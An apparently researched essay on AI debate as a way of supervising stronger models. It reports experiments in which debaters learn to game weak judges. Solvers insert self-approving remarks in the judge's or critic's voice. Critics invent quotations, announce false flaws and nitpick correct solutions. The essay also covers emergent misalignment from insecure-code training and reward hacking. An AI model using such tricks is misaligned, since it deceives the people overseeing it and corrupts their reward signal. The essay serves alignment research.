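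People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Assigned sides can therefore help people even when one of the two debaters almost certainly rejects the side it argues. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, likewise found that both human and model judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

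Model judges did less well in the 2026 experiments. With no beliefs planted in their prompts, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so on average it would have done better to ignore the debate. A developer training on a weak model's verdicts could therefore reward good arguments for false answers.

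After reading a debate between two copies of Opus 4.5, people were right 57.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which the experimenters considered a weaker model, was right about 85% of the time before reading any debate. On questions like these, a person would do better to ask a model directly. Because the experiment used well-documented facts, it provides little evidence about questions where the developer has reason to distrust the model's direct answer.

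### Does role-played dissent work?

Research on human groups gives another reason to be cautious. A debater assigned the mutiny is playing devil's advocate, and Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups benefited less from a member in that role than from one who really disagreed.

Part of the effect probably doesn't carry over to assigned-side debate. In a group, real dissent shows that at least one informed person has reached a different conclusion from the same facts and is willing to be unpopular for it. Other members may then reconsider their own reasoning. The judge of an assigned-side debate only has to compare two cases, and knows that neither speaker chose its side. Without assigned sides, there would often be no dissent, because copies of one model tend to agree.

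Assigning a side still loses information. Suppose a critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones. Its objection makes the odds that a solution is wrong eight times higher, even before the judge reads the argument. An opponent assigned to object does so every time, so the judge can learn only from the content of its argument. If the judge can't evaluate the arguments, only the free critic's objection is useful.

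The comparison also suggests that, before assigning sides, a developer could ask several differently trained models the same question and, where they disagree, let each argue for its own answer. The developer would then need to assign sides only where all the models agree. A shared mistake is hardest to notice on those questions, so the reference model would still have to argue well for an answer it rejects.

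## What rewards for winning do to honesty within the role

A model may argue honestly within its role at first, then stop once training rewards it for winning. The most detailed evidence comes from a debate-training experiment at Google DeepMind, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. The solver became more truthful, but the critic stopped admitting when the solver was right.

### The DeepMind experiment

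A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both solver and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training run.

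The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the votes determined how the solver and critic split the reward. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained a solver with no critic, and another rewarded for matching the true answer.

The solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with true answers as the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also needed the true answers to find each peak, so developers who use debate because they don't have the true answers couldn't find it this way.

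The results after the peak therefore matter more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts kept tracking whether answers were correct.

The solver trained without a critic had learned to fool the judge by writing remarks into its solutions that approved of its own work, in the voice of the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one published solution to a counting problem, the solver wrote "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name, and the judge accepted the wrong answer. A solver trained against a real critic didn't use these tricks late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

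### Why the critic stopped conceding

The reward explains why critics that often conceded early in training rarely did so by the end. Suppose the solution is correct. If the critic confirms it and the judge gives the solution all eight votes, the critic earns nothing. If the critic complains that the problem doesn't specify real or complex numbers, and one of the eight votes changes, it earns 0.125. Training samples several critiques of the same solution and favors those that score higher, so the complaint becomes more likely. Kenton and colleagues found that critics did learn to make such complaints, which seldom won a majority but sometimes earned part of the reward.

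Rewards for winning do favor honesty when the solution is wrong. In one published debate, the solver claimed that an expression reached its minimum at a certain value. The critic correctly pointed out that the variables can't all be positive real numbers at that value, and the judge checked this and rejected the solution. But a solver that is right 75% of the time gives its critic a wrong solution in only one debate out of four. As the solver improves, the critic's honest opinion earns a reward less often.

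Despite its different prompt, the honest broker ended up attacking and nitpicking like the critic that was told to attack, because both received the same reward.

El and Zou reported a similar result outside debate in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. The models became more persuasive and more deceptive, even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

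The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The judge could have caught these falsehoods by rereading the text, but it was easily swayed, so they won the critic votes. In the version with no rebuttal, the solver couldn't object to them.

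In another test with the weakened judge, the critic was prompted to mislead. Training didn't stop it from making up arithmetic errors. The judge kept accepting them, so stopping would have lowered the critic's reward.

The critic could have learned to recognise correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues separately trained a critic on a frozen solver's work and rewarded it for classifying each solution correctly against the true answers, it learned to do so reasonably well. They also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which included defending correct solutions. Progress was slow, and they suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade to teach the critic much. So even a reward for honest persuasion may train honesty poorly if the judge doesn't respond to honest arguments.

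### Why the solver became more truthful

In the clearest test of the solver's honesty, the prompt told it to work out the correct answer privately, then hide a subtle mistake in its visible solution and reach a wrong answer. At first the solver obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as under the normal prompt.

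Correct answers earned the solver more reward because they were easier to defend. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. A solver that knows the correct answer then earns, on average, more than twice as much reward by giving it. That advantage disappears if the solver learns to make wrong solutions equally convincing. The critic helps prevent this by keeping wrong solutions hard to defend.

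Solvers without a critic also abandoned the dishonest prompt, because the judge could already reject many wrong answers. The critic did protect against the later decline, when a solver working alone learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues call the prompt a relatively mild test, and it doesn't show what would happen to a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training.

The accuracy of final answers is also a narrow measure of honesty, because a solver can reach a correct answer through reasoning that is weak by its own assessment, and a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. Solvers' rebuttals looked much less honest than their answers. When they could reply to the critic in front of the weakened judge, they used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

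These results suggest that rewarding debaters for winning encourages truthfulness only when they can win by telling the truth. The solver could change its answer, so it was rewarded for giving a correct one. The critic's reward always came from votes against the solver, so it never gained by confirming a correct solution. A debater assigned the mutiny in the ship example is in the same position as the critic. If it admits that the storm is the better answer, it loses, even if the storm would be easy to defend. The solver's improvement is a reason to let debaters choose their answers, but it isn't evidence that a debater with an assigned side would stay honest under the same kind of reward.

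Kenton and colleagues didn't intend the critic to be honest in every case. In a post about the experiment, they explain that they would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and say it may lie without the protocol having failed. They were still disappointed that their critics demanded verdicts in capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws, and they call this hacking of the judge one of the main drawbacks to address.

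Their defence of a lying critic is strong if a developer discards both the critic and its speeches. But the solver and critic were the same model, and about half of each training batch rewarded that model for arguing as the critic. A developer who keeps the solver therefore also keeps weights trained to attack correct solutions.

### Other ways of rewarding debaters

Wells and colleagues found a more serious version of the same problem in a concurrent experiment. They trained a smaller open model on mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter judge in one set of runs. The critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic spoke twice, it learned to say first that the solution appeared correct and then attack it in the last speech of the debate, when the solver could no longer reply.

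The solver's accuracy still improved in the runs by Wells and colleagues. This is possible because training compares solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts a correct solution in 20% of debates and a wrong one in 5%, the correct one still gets more reward on average, even though it usually loses. Accuracy can therefore rise while the critic's honesty and the judge's verdicts get worse. The result is preliminary, with only one random seed for each arrangement.

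Kenton and colleagues think their results were better partly because their problems were harder. They believe the model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems, which led the experimenters to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word). Differences in the judges and the length of the critiques could also have contributed. The critic could speak last in both experiments, so speaking last can't fully explain the difference in results.

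Arcadia Alignment studied pressure to win without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and the researchers simulated selecting the versions that a judge scored best for each side. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, but the same selection improved accuracy when the judge also read an ordinary critique of each solution.

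Selecting harsher critiques added no clear benefit, so a developer might get most of the advantage from a critic that has never been rewarded for winning, which would remove the incentive to bluff. But selection can't show all the effects of training, because Arcadia Alignment selected separately on each question, while training can teach a critic one trick that works on all of them. The DeepMind results suggest that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over better than skill at mathematics did. Their preliminary training runs with a frozen critic also did no better than training without a critic.

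False accusations can have a simpler cause than the reward. To save money, Arcadia Alignment had its critics write without hidden reasoning. They often announced a few flaws, realised these weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By then the judge had good reason to doubt them. Hidden reasoning would let a critic discard such accusations before making them, though DeepMind's critics had it and still learned to bluff.

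Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to favour honesty when both sides play their best strategies. In the version that Guan and Hou trained, the estimator gives a probability p that a claim is true and receives a penalty of (y − p)², where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The estimator minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes. If it thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, it expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80%, 0.20 for saying 100%, and 0.25 for saying 50%. Unlike DeepMind's critic, it gains from confirming a claim it believes.

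Using the formula requires knowing which claims are true. Guan and Hou had stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, check the final claims several times and took a majority vote. An estimator that learns from these checks isn't being trained to persuade a weak judge, so the experiment doesn't show that debate can replace the checks.

Guan and Hou report that their agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They conclude that a game can favour honesty in theory even when training can't find the honest strategy. Their models were very small, so weak models may have contributed to the failure as much as the rewards did. An estimator that gives 50% for everything may be withholding information, or it might have none.

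One of their untrained baselines also shows how a scoring error could reward evasion. Some debates appeared to have a perfect penalty of zero only because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability. Training on a reward with the same error would teach the estimator not to answer.

### Remedies within the game

Most remedies researchers have tried make debates harder to win by trickery. None of these training runs tested a direct penalty for false quotations.

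| Remedy | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word limits on critiques | Yes, by Kenton and colleagues, at 50, 100 and 150 words | Stopped critics from winning through length, but they still nitpicked |
| Rebuttal by the solver | Yes, by Kenton and colleagues, and by Arcadia Alignment through selection | Helped a weakened judge, with mixed results elsewhere |
| Draws | Yes, in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues | No better than training without a critic |
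| Reward for classifying solutions correctly | Yes, by Kenton and colleagues, using true answers and a frozen solver | The critic learned to recognise correct solutions |
| Penalty for false quotations | No | |
| Reward for justified concession to a judge | No | |

Word limits stop debaters from exploiting the judge by overwhelming it with text, but they don't reduce the reward for a short lie. With a 150-word limit, DeepMind's critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy held up. Tight limits also hurt honest critics, since a subtle error may take more than 100 words to explain.

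A rebuttal lets the solver point out an invented quotation. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttals. Rebuttals gave no further benefit when the judge was normal. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

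The rebuttal didn't make critics honest in the DeepMind runs, where they bluffed in much the same way whether or not the solver could reply. In one debate, the critic asked the judge to examine a harmless piece of calculus, calling it crucial to the solution although the answer didn't depend on it. The solver's reply that its calculus was correct protected the verdict, and the judge accepted the solution.

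A developer could target the lie itself by subtracting a penalty from the critic's reward for each false quotation. A program can check quotations in a critique against the solution, since both are in the transcript. Khan and colleagues used similar software to mark quotations for a judge. The expected penalty has to exceed what the critic gains by lying. If an invented quotation wins four extra votes out of eight, the critic gains 0.5, so the penalty must be above 0.5 if the program catches every such quotation and above 1 if it catches half. The program would still miss a critic that falsely claims, without quoting anything, that the solver misread the problem.

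Wells and colleagues suggest a broader penalty for the critic whenever the solver shows that an objection is spurious. They also suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can attack without risking a reply. They report no test of either idea. For the broader penalty, someone other than the solver would have to decide which objections are spurious, because the solver would gain by calling them all spurious. If the weak judge decides, a persuasive critic could escape the penalty the same way it wins debates.

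Rewarding concessions supplies the missing incentive. Suppose an honest objection to a wrong solution scores 0.7 on average for the critic, and a nitpick about a correct one scores 0.125. With a reward of 0.3 for conceding, the critic would score higher by confirming correct solutions and attacking wrong ones. Before a weaker judge, a bluff might score 0.6. The reward would then have to be between 0.6 and 0.7, and a developer without true answers could easily miss that range. If the reward is too high, the critic will concede everything.

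Auditing some concessions on problems with known answers would help, because the developer could withhold the critic's reward for conceding if the solution is wrong. The concession also has to be binding. Otherwise a critic could collect the reward and then attack the solution in its last speech. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues learned to do much the same without any reward for conceding.

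*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a way to encourage concession without knowing the true answers. The judge gives an interim verdict after each argument, which adds 1 to the winner's running score and takes 2 from the loser's. Suppose a false objection wins the first verdict but would lose the next, because the opponent would refute it. If the debate continues with probability p, the objection scores 1 − 2p on average. If conceding scores zero, it is better than objecting when p is above one half. This incentive depends on the judge recognising the refutation, which DeepMind's weakened judge might not do reliably.

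### No run with an honest anchor

None of these training runs tied the debaters to a reference model chosen for its honesty. Only Guan and Hou report a KL penalty, and they chose the reference model for that penalty for efficiency. Arcadia Alignment came closer in one respect, because it selected speeches from models whose weights it hadn't changed. But it did not train a policy against a penalty, and it mainly measured the accuracy of the solutions.

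A useful experiment would repeat the DeepMind run with the weakened judge, where lying could earn critics the most reward. It would compare training with no penalty, training with a penalty for departing from an ordinary assistant, and training with a penalty for departing from a model that argues readily but doesn't invent evidence. The researchers would count false quotations, objections to correct solutions and honest confirmations, and measure the solver's accuracy.

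The formula for the penalised optimum suggests that an honest reference would do more to prevent inventions than to preserve confirmations, because the penalty restrains behaviour that the reference almost never shows. Suppose the reference confirms 80% of correct solutions and objects to the other 20%, and an objection wins one extra vote in eight. At β = 0.1, the trained critic would object to about 47% of correct solutions. At β = 0.5, it would object to about 24%, but the stronger penalty would also make it slower to learn better criticism. The experiment would show whether a more honest critic still keeps the solver from fooling the judge, or whether the solver's accuracy depends on a critic that attacks everything.

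## Whether arguing a side changes later answers in the same conversation

Rewards for winning change a debater's weights, so they can't affect a reference model whose weights are frozen. But a language model's answers also depend on the preceding text, which in a debate includes the speeches it gave for its side. A reference that answers "a storm" in a new conversation might answer differently just after arguing for the mutiny.

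This dependence also affects the KL penalty. In a debate with several turns, the penalty compares the policy with the reference on each new speech, given a transcript that includes the policy's own earlier speeches. Suppose the reference would invent a threat from the first mate in one debate out of 1,000. A policy that always invents one adds about 6.9 nats of divergence the first time. Once the threat is in the transcript, the reference might mention it again half the time, and a policy that always repeats it adds about 0.7 nats. If the reference goes along with what its side has already claimed, the penalty discourages the first falsehood much more than the ones that build on it.

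### People who argue an assigned side

Research on this effect in people goes back to a 1954 study of role playing and opinion change by Irving Janis and Bert King. Later laboratory experiments found that people who argue for a position tend to persuade themselves of it. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele looked for the same effect at international debating competitions, which randomly assign experienced debaters to a side.

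Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions, two in person and two online. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare for each motion, such as one to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. They answered one survey after preparing and another after the hour-long debate, before hearing the result.

In the surveys, debaters estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true, such as the claim that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. They also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion, which kept confidence in their own skill out of the answer. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

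| Measure | Gap between the two sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facts that help the proposing side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that the proposing side wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online competitions only) |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps, not statistically significant | 0.20 steps |

The two groups held the same factual beliefs at the start of the competition. The gap opened before anyone gave a speech, so preparing a case was enough to produce it. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This difference explains about 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence.

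Hearing the other side didn't reliably close the gap. Debaters could list more opposing arguments after the debate than before, but none of the three measures changed by a statistically significant amount. In the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs on the second day was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. The researchers couldn't follow debaters for longer.

The effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation for beliefs and confidence. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. Debaters could win money for accurate answers, so answering out of loyalty to their side would have hurt their chances, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference to the bias. This suggests that their estimates really changed. The result also counts against Samuel Johnson's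 confident claim that advocates drop their role when they leave court, though a shift of a few points is far from the general dishonesty that worried Boswell.

### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first of two studies, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. After each essay, the researchers told the model that the next task was unrelated and asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". It then rated Putin's leadership and record on four seven-point scales.

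The ratings were 2.2 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay, and 1.8 lower after a hostile one, than in the conversations about the normal distribution. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the model rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after a hostile one. The figures in standard deviations probably exaggerate the contrast with people, because one model's answers vary less between runs than opinions vary between people.

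In the second study, with 900 conversations, the prompt either ordered the model to write one kind of essay or said that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 4.2 standard deviations with this nominal choice and 3.2 without it. People usually change their attitudes little when someone orders them to write, since they can attribute the essay to the order. Lehr and colleagues therefore took the effect of choice as evidence that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they did not claim that it is conscious.

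A debater assigned B is much like the model in the "no choice" condition. The order didn't prevent a large shift there, so a developer can't assume that assigning the side will keep later answers independent of the speech.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, rejected the comparison with a human self. They pointed out that any effect in a language model comes from its context window, the text it can draw on while writing, and that small changes to a prompt can have large and unintuitive effects. In the preprint of their commentary, they report that an essay's tone shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote the essay. The original researchers replied in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidated the critics' evidence.

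Both sides accept that GPT-4o's ratings move after an essay, but they dispute whether it matters that the model wrote the essay itself. In a debate, the opponent's speeches should partly cancel the debater's own if every speech in the transcript shifts the answer equally. If a model's own speeches shift its answer more, the opponent's speeches won't be enough to restore the original answer.

### What longer conversations do

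In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them another task, then asked the question again. In one condition, pairs of models from different families debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. GPT-5's stated answer changed 54.7% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1's 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's 24.4%. When GPT-5 instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its rating moved by an average of 29 points.

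The researchers also gave the models tasks in which their choice of action implied a view. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice of action 40% of the time, more often than it changed its stated answer. A model may therefore act differently after a debate even if its stated answer stays the same.

Reading had a smaller effect. After long political texts, Grok 4's answers to survey questions changed 27.2% of the time and GPT-5's 13.5%. Geng and colleagues measured every shift immediately, so their results don't show how long the shifts last. Their main comparison has no control in which a model answers twice with nothing in between, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The debate results also don't separate the influence of a model's own speeches from that of its opponent's.

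Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, as it processed correct and incorrect answers to basic yes-or-no questions. They fitted a simple classifier to these recordings that could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The classifier might have learned only to detect the answer the model was expected to give, so they also trained it on conversations in which a user had declared "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers.

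They then applied the classifier after longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions about the conversation's topic, the classifier now tended to label wrong answers as factual and right ones as non-factual. Gemma's own accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions. On general factual questions, it fell only from 99% to 95%.

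The experiment closest to debate used a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming that they were conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the classifier's output switched depending on which side the model was playing.

For most of these conversations, Lampinen and colleagues replayed text from elsewhere as if Gemma had written it, and this worked about as well as having Gemma take part in the consciousness conversation itself. A reference model in debate training also reads text it didn't write, the policy's speeches, as its own side's earlier turns. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change, so smaller models may be less affected.

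### Three explanations

These shifts may occur because the arguments raised points the model's first answer had missed, so it changed its estimate. The model may instead still be answering as the advocate. It may also be staying consistent with the text so far, since a document that favours one answer usually continues to favour it.

Asking the question again in an empty conversation shows that the shift came from the debate text, but not which explanation is correct. The reference model's weights are frozen, so removing the debate restores its original answers whatever caused the shift, unless a memory feature carries the text over. To find the cause, an experimenter has to control what the model reads before the question. The table shows which answer each explanation predicts if it alone applies and the model originally answered "storm".

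| What the model reads before a plain question | Changed its estimate | Keeping to the role | Consistent with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story alone, in a new conversation | Storm | Storm | Storm |
| The story and its speech for the mutiny, then a notice that the role has ended | Mutiny | Storm | Mutiny |
| The story and a neutral list of points for both answers, in a new conversation | Mutiny | Storm | Storm |
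| The story and someone else's speech that repeats "mutiny" without evidence, in a new conversation | Storm | Storm | Mutiny |

The notice needs its own control, because a model might take it as a hint that its last speech was wrong. The experimenter should give the same notice to a copy of the model that has just argued for the storm. If that copy then switches to the mutiny, the notice is causing models to reject whichever side they just argued.

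Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar after the chakra conversation. They added an exchange in which the user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticises them. The classifier's output moved substantially back towards the correct answers, but still did no better than chance. The model may have partly left its role, or it may have stayed consistent with the conversation, which now contained a criticism of the false claims. Telling the model about the evaluation without including the criticism would have been a better test of whether the role had ended.

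Lampinen and colleagues' scripted argument is better evidence for role-keeping, because the earlier speeches stay in the conversation and a considered estimate shouldn't reverse every time the other side speaks. Clearly fictional stories also changed the classifier's output much less than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken a position. The researchers favour the role-keeping explanation, but they tested few conversations and haven't shown that the activity they measured causes the answers.

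The Putin ratings better fit the explanation that the model was keeping its answers consistent with the text. They followed the essay even after the model had been told to disregard it, and the critics' result suggests that it didn't matter who wrote the essay. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in topic to each survey question, and the shifts in the models' answers didn't consistently shrink. This is compatible with the same explanation, because the shifts should have shrunk if the models were learning from those sentences. But the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which can miss the ones that make the argument.

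A changed estimate is the best explanation for the human debaters but the weakest for GPT-4o, which already knew a great deal about Putin and received no new information before writing. Changed estimates could matter more in a real debate, where an opponent may quote a page the model overlooked. In none of these experiments could a model settle the question by rereading a text it had been given, so they may overstate how far a debater would move on the captain's reasons for turning back.

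### Asking the debater about the captain

Suppose a developer gives the reference model the story in 100 new conversations and asks why the captain turned back, and it answers "a storm" in 95. In another 100 conversations, the model argues for the mutiny before it gets the same question, and it answers "a storm" in 70. If telling the model that the debate is over raises this to 90, and the control shows that the notice doesn't just reverse its answers, then about 20 of the 25 lost answers were probably lost because the model was still arguing its assigned side.

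Whether the answer "a mutiny" is a lie also depends on its cause. If the speech brought out something in the story that changed the model's estimate, the answer is sincere, even though it is wrong. If the model understood that the developer wanted its own view and still kept to its side, it lied. If it was only continuing the text, it gave a false answer without intending to deceive, but the developer still can't rely on the answer.

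A judge who questions the debater during the debate can't tell these cases apart from the answer alone. The developer can at least get the reference's original answer by starting a new conversation that contains only the story. This may not work for the policy, because training could have changed its weights so that it gives the advocate's answer even in a new conversation.

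## Whether training on advocacy changes sincere answers

Researchers could test whether debate training changes a model's sincere answers by asking it the same questions before and after the training, but no known study has done this. The closest evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code, to lie on instruction, or to persuade.

### How a habit could spread

Training on advocacy could change a model's sincere answers at two points. If the chosen model won't argue an assigned side, the developer may first train it on debate transcripts and freeze a copy of the result as the reference. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. Any harm the transcripts did to sincere answers would be hard to undo, because the reference would share it and the KL penalty would keep the policy close to the reference. The penalty covers only debate prompts, so reinforcement learning could also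 harm sincere answers outside debate without incurring any penalty.

A toy model shows how far training on debate speeches could shift a language model's plain answers, which come from the same weights. Let g be the log-odds that the language model gives the wrong answer, "a mutiny", when asked plainly, and let g + d be the log-odds when its prompt assigns it that side. During debate training, a small rise in g helps as much as a small rise in d, so gradient descent raises both equally. Suppose the language model starts by answering 1% of plain questions wrongly. If training has to raise the log-odds in debates by 4, half of that goes into g, and wrong answers rise to 7%. If the language model already argues its assigned side when told to, and training adds only 0.5, they rise to 1.3%.

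A real network has billions of parameters and may separate the two settings better or worse than the toy model does. But the toy model gives a reason to prefer a reference model that already argues an assigned side on request over one that has to learn to.

Assigning sides evenly also offers some protection. For every copy of the model that argues for the mutiny, another argues for the storm, so their effects on plain answers should roughly cancel. In the preference training that Arnesen and colleagues ran, both speeches in each pair defended the same side, so unless one of them conceded, the comparison rewarded more persuasive arguing and never "mutiny" over "storm". Habits that help on either side, such as overstating the evidence or ignoring the other case, don't cancel, and they seem more likely to carry over into plain answers than any particular falsehood.

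### Insecure code, with and without a reason

The best-studied case of a narrow habit spreading involves computer code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about factual questions in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model.

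*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, gives some of the original figures. About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, and 65% were when the wording evoked programming. Misaligned models also scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, lower than the original model. That drop bears most directly on sincere answers, because nobody had asked these models to say anything false.

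Betley's team also ran a control with the same insecure code, but in which users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a computer security class. Models trained on these exchanges did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers' explanation was that the stated reason accounts for the code without any ill intent. When nobody has asked for insecure code, the person most likely to write it is someone who means the user harm, and training makes the model resemble that person.

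### Giving permission during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this control into a general method. They added a prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removed it for testing. In one demonstration, they rewrote the answers to mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 often learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English.

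The same method worked on emergent misalignment. When trained with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but its broader misbehaviour almost disappeared. The same prompt also reduced the misalignment caused by training on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and the smaller amount caused by training on a harmless collection of odd artistic tastes.

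Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the training examples less surprising, so that training has less to change. In the toy model, this is the case where the log-odds need to rise by only 0.5. Two of their tests support this explanation. In one, a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code gave no protection. In the other, they taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then protected it about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A matching prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well, so the explanation is incomplete.

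A second group developed the same method at the same time, and one of its experiments comes close to advocacy. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a Qwen model on 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change a poster's opinion. Four of the five instructions they tried, such as one to write a mean and disrespectful response, left the model less abusive under ordinary prompts. It also became slightly more persuasive, as scored by a model. A developer of debate models would want the same outcome, a model that keeps the skill with less of the bad behavior.

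Inoculation is sensitive to wording. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which users were always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Preliminary runs suggested that longer training may weaken the protection. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

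Both groups used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results apply better to training on transcripts than to training on rewards. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to reward-hack during reinforcement learning at Anthropic became more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that hacking was allowed cut this broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. The reinforcement learning setup resembles debate training because the model learned from rewards for its own attempts. When MacDiarmid's team instead added the permission to finished episodes and fine-tuned a model on them, they still found misalignment, especially in tests where the model had to act rather than just chat.

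### When permission stops protecting

These successes come mostly from tests whose prompts look nothing like the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues repeated several of the experiments with questions that contained a cue from training, and much of the misbehaviour returned. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found the same in small Qwen models trained on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sporting advice.

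| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, one-fifth insecure code and the rest helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a stated purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code requested for a stated purpose | Near zero | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, its own lies, told on instruction | Little or none | 11.6% |
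| Qwen2.5 7B, bad advice, with the "malicious, evil" prompt | 1.2% | 48.1% |

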